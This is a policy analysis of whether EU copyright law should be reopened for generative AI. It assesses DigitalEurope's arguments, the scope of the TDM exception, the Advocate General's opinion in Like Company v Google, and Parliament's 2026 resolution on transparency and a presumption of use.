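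The good grades of some small developers show that providers can fill in the template properly. These grades do not disprove the trade-secret argument, because a developer that already publishes its data has little left to protect. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it decided what the template should require, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for omitting a crawler's name or the list of domains.

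The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores repeated formal requests risks a fine. The AI Office does not appear to have published a finding on the quality of any provider's summary.

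## Whether to reopen EU copyright law

### DigitalEurope's case for leaving the Directive alone

The Code and the template apply existing law. Some legislators and rightsholders think the law needs changing, because the Copyright Directive lets developers mine works unless the rightsholder objects. DigitalEurope opposes changing it. In November 2024 it argued that the Directive is a negotiated compromise whose definition of text and data mining already covers AI training. It said that several years of talks on a new text would reduce legal certainty and solve none of the current problems with implementation.

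The forecast of several years is plausible for a general revision. According to DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), EU legislative negotiations between 2019 and 2024 took about 20 months on average, and those on the AI Act took 39. The Copyright Directive took 31 months, and the member states then had two more years to write it into national law. Narrow amendments can go faster. The Digital Omnibus on AI took about eight months, but legislators had an August deadline, which a copyright revision would not have.

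The claim that a new law would solve nothing is less convincing. Some of the problems are technical. Bitkom complains that few websites use TDMRep, for example, and a new directive would not change that. But legislators could answer in a sentence the legal question of whether a photographer's opt-out still applies when a travel blog copies her picture.

### Whether the 2019 exception covers generative AI

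The Directive's definition of TDM covers "any automated analytical technique" for drawing information, such as patterns, from digital text and data. Training a language model fits this definition fairly well. The program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors, so the weights come to record patterns in the language.

The contrary reading depends on what the developer uses the patterns for. A researcher who mines medical articles for a drug's side effects produces a finding, while a developer produces a model that can write articles, which may compete with the originals. The definition sets no condition on how the miner later uses the information, which favours DigitalEurope. Competition matters more under the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. Under that test, an exception may apply only in special cases, may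 not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and may not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests.

DigitalEurope also wrote that AI "was widely discussed" during the 2018 negotiations, citing the open letter of November 2018, when Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in final talks. The letter is weak evidence for this. It came from supporters of a broad exception, so it can show what they wanted but not what legislators understood. Its title refers to a thriving "research and innovation sector" and does not mention AI. Even if legislators did discuss AI, they did so four years before ChatGPT and may not have imagined models that produce articles and pictures for sale.

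The AI Act gives DigitalEurope better support. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to respect opt-outs under the Copyright Directive. If the TDM exception did not cover training at all, developers would need permission for every protected work and an opt-out would add nothing. The legislators who passed the Act in 2024 therefore seem to have assumed that the exception can cover training. Their assumption does not bind the Court of Justice when it interprets the 2019 directive.

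The legal scholar Nicola Lucchi reached the opposite conclusion in a study for Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, which published it on 9 July 2025. According to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi found that large-scale AI training goes far beyond the TDM exceptions and that the opt-out system is poorly suited to it. He urged legislators to put more weight on consent, payment and transparency, but did not draft a detailed proposal.

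DigitalEurope's wish to keep the Directive as it is depends heavily on its own reading of Article 4. Under that reading, rightsholders who want payment for works they have not reserved must persuade legislators to change the rule. But if Lucchi is right about the scope of the exception, many developers already need licences, and they would be the ones who need a new law to make their training lawful.

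### The *Like Company* case

The Court of Justice may leave this question open in *Like Company*. The claimant, which runs news and other web portals in Hungary, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

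In his November opinion, Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the Court of Justice of the EU declare both training questions inadmissible, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers. For completeness, he added that the TDM exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works.

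Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, accepted that training involves copying works. After examining the exception's wording, context and purpose, he concluded that the three-step test does not call for a different reading. In his view, training under the exception neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that the exception does not let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

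This supports DigitalEurope's reading much more strongly than the 2018 letter does, and it contradicts Lucchi's reading. But Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. His opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow his advice on admissibility, they will say nothing about training, and the dispute will have to wait for another case.

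Szpunar was less favourable to AI companies on chatbots' answers. Gemini can look up current articles on the web and use them in a reply, which he advised may infringe a publisher's rights. It matters whether the chatbot got round a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's recognisable wording to the point that readers no longer need the original. Publishers have no right over the facts themselves. In his view, the chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. If the Court agrees, publishers will gain some protection from chatbots without a change to the Directive.

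Some copyright scholars warned in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a hasty ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Creators might still have no say over the use of their work and no fair share of the revenue. The warning applies equally to legislation, since large companies can afford licences that a European start-up cannot.

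### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU copyright legislation, and it does not clearly call for reopening the Directive. In paragraph 2, Parliament describes current copyright law as insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and calls for "an additional legal framework". In paragraph 15, it asks the Commission to assess first whether existing law is adequate, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". An additional framework could be a separate law, so someone could support the resolution without wanting to rewrite the Directive.

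**Itemised transparency.** In Recital Y, part of the introduction, Parliament states that providers must give "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". Its numbered requests to the Commission are milder. In paragraph 12, it asks for further work on the template and for transparency and documentation of sources, which providers would give to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). According to the recital, merely naming the content used does not reveal a trade secret, but in paragraph 12 Parliament asks for a balance between transparency and confidentiality. An intermediary could help by telling rightsholders about their own works without showing competitors the whole list.

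In paragraph 24 of its resolution, Parliament asks the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not fully met the resolution's transparency obligations, a court would assume that the provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise. A provider that lost such a case would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

The presumption would help a regional newspaper whose website ranks too low to appear in a provider's summary. Now the publisher has to show that the provider copied its articles, although the provider holds nearly all the evidence. With the presumption, the provider would have to produce records showing, for instance, that its crawler never visited the site. If Szpunar is right about the exception, the publisher would still need a valid opt-out, because unlicensed use can be lawful.

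The proposed presumption could be triggered too easily. The resolution's transparency obligations go beyond present law, so a provider that completed the template correctly but did not list every work might face the presumption for almost any work. It would then have to prove that a text was absent from a huge collection, including copies on other people's websites. A presumption that applied only to providers that ignored the template would be easier to defend and would give providers a stronger reason to name their crawlers and list their domains.

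Parliament wants rightsholders to receive fair and proportionate payment through a working licensing market. They would decide whether to license their works and at what price, and Parliament rejected a global licence for a flat fee. It also asked the Commission to examine immediate payment for past uses where no licensing market had yet developed.

Payment for past uses is the hardest of these requests to justify in general terms. Rightsholders can already claim damages if a developer broke the law, and if the exception applied, the developer would have to pay retroactively for a use that was legal and free at the time. The case for future payment is better, because legislators may decide that the 2019 rule has shifted too much value from creators to developers. They would then probably have to change Article 4 or add a new right to payment alongside it.

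The other requests could be met without changing the Copyright Directive. The duty to publish a summary is in the AI Act, so legislators would have to amend that Act to require a complete list of works. They could put a presumption of use in the AI Act or in the rules on enforcing intellectual property rights. The rightsholder coalition's July 2025 demands, published by News Media Europe, also concerned documents under the AI Act. DigitalEurope's argument against reopening the Directive therefore does not answer all the demands for stronger rules.

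### The Commission's review

The Directive requires the Commission to review it, but not before June 2026. A review need not end in a proposal to change the law. From 13 May to 25 June 2026, the Commission held a call for evidence covering both an evaluation of how the Directive has worked and an impact assessment. Impact assessments compare options for new measures, so the Commission was at least preparing for the possibility of a proposal.

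The European Commission answered Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, which is dated July 2026 but was evidently written before June. The Commission promised to examine the effect of the TDM exceptions and to "explore the need for adjustments" to copyright law or for additional measures. It also said it would look at ways to make licensing easier, strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and help them obtain information. It neither accepted nor rejected the presumption of use. On transparency, it defended the template but said it would review it if experience showed a need.

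The Commission also wrote that the Court would rule on the TDM exception in *Like Company*, but this is less certain after Szpunar's opinion. If the judges decline to answer, DigitalEurope's point about legal certainty becomes weaker, because leaving the Directive alone would leave a central question unsettled until another suitable case reaches the Court. A revision would also take time, but its outcome would not depend on which publisher sues which company.

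DigitalEurope does not appear to have published a response to the call for evidence. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, has taken a similar position, so support for waiting is not limited to industry. It asked the Commission to keep a broad TDM exception and to prioritise enforcing the AI Act's new copyright and transparency duties.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defended the opt-out on economic grounds. Meta, a DigitalEurope member in 2024, paid for the research. Biga argued that talk of "balance" hides a trade-off, since easier access to training data leaves less direct benefit for its owners. In his view, the opt-out gives up some of the economic gain from unrestricted mining but avoids greater obstacles, including licences for every work and a presumption of use. He added that copyright still applies to what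 a trained model produces.

Biga describes the choice more frankly than DigitalEurope, which speaks of a delicate balance. But payments to creators are not simply a loss to AI development. Parliament argued that developers need a fairly paid creative sector because it supplies high-quality training data. Copyright in a model's output also does little to help a journalist if the model writes a competing article in entirely different words.

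### DigitalEurope's requests to change other laws

DigitalEurope wants legislators to leave the Copyright Directive alone, but it has asked them to change the AI Act considerably. Its paper of 16 February 2026 called for a separate, quick law to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so that legislators could take more time over the rest. It also asked them to remove the requirements to register high-risk systems and put CE marking on software, and to leave AI in regulated products to the laws for each sector. CCIA Europe (2026) also wanted a simpler AI Act, and called the omnibus an "important and timely opportunity" to simplify it.

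DigitalEurope's paper does not mention copyright or Article 53, and the omnibus as adopted left both copyright duties unchanged. Two of its requests would still have affected the supervision of general-purpose models. DigitalEurope wanted to make the AI Office independent of the Commission department it belongs to, because it thought one body should not both write and enforce rules. It also wanted to remove the power in Article 92(3) to demand source code when the AI Office evaluates a model. Source code rarely reveals which works a developer trained on, so removing this power would probably have made little difference to copyright.

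Wanting to amend the AI Act is consistent with wanting to leave copyright law unchanged. DigitalEurope could point out that companies cannot comply properly with the high-risk rules while the technical standards are missing, whereas developers already use the TDM exception. The February paper also favours "implementation over new legislative initiatives", in line with DigitalEurope's 2024 position on copyright.

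DigitalEurope's more general reasons for not reopening the Directive are harder to reconcile with its requests to change other laws. In November 2024 it argued against reopening the Directive partly because work on applying the AI Act had only just begun. Seven months later it asked for amendments to the AI Act. DigitalEurope's *Digital omnibus* (2026) asks legislators to make data sharing under the Data Act voluntary by default, five months after companies had to start complying with parts of that law. In the same paper, DigitalEurope complains that companies face prolonged uncertainty while legislators negotiate changes to the rules on switching between cloud services. It evidently accepts some uncertainty when it expects a better law to result.

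The closest comparison is data protection, where DigitalEurope wants legislation to remove doubts about training AI on personal data. Its campaign page *Digital Omnibus* asks legislators to confirm that companies with a "legitimate interest" may use data to train AI under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Legislators could similarly remove the doubts about copyright by stating in the Directive that TDM includes the training of generative models, but DigitalEurope has not asked for this. A likely reason is that reopening the Directive would also let Parliament add a duty to pay or weaken the exception. That is a sensible reason for a lobby group to oppose a revision, but it concerns the probable result more than the time the negotiations would take.
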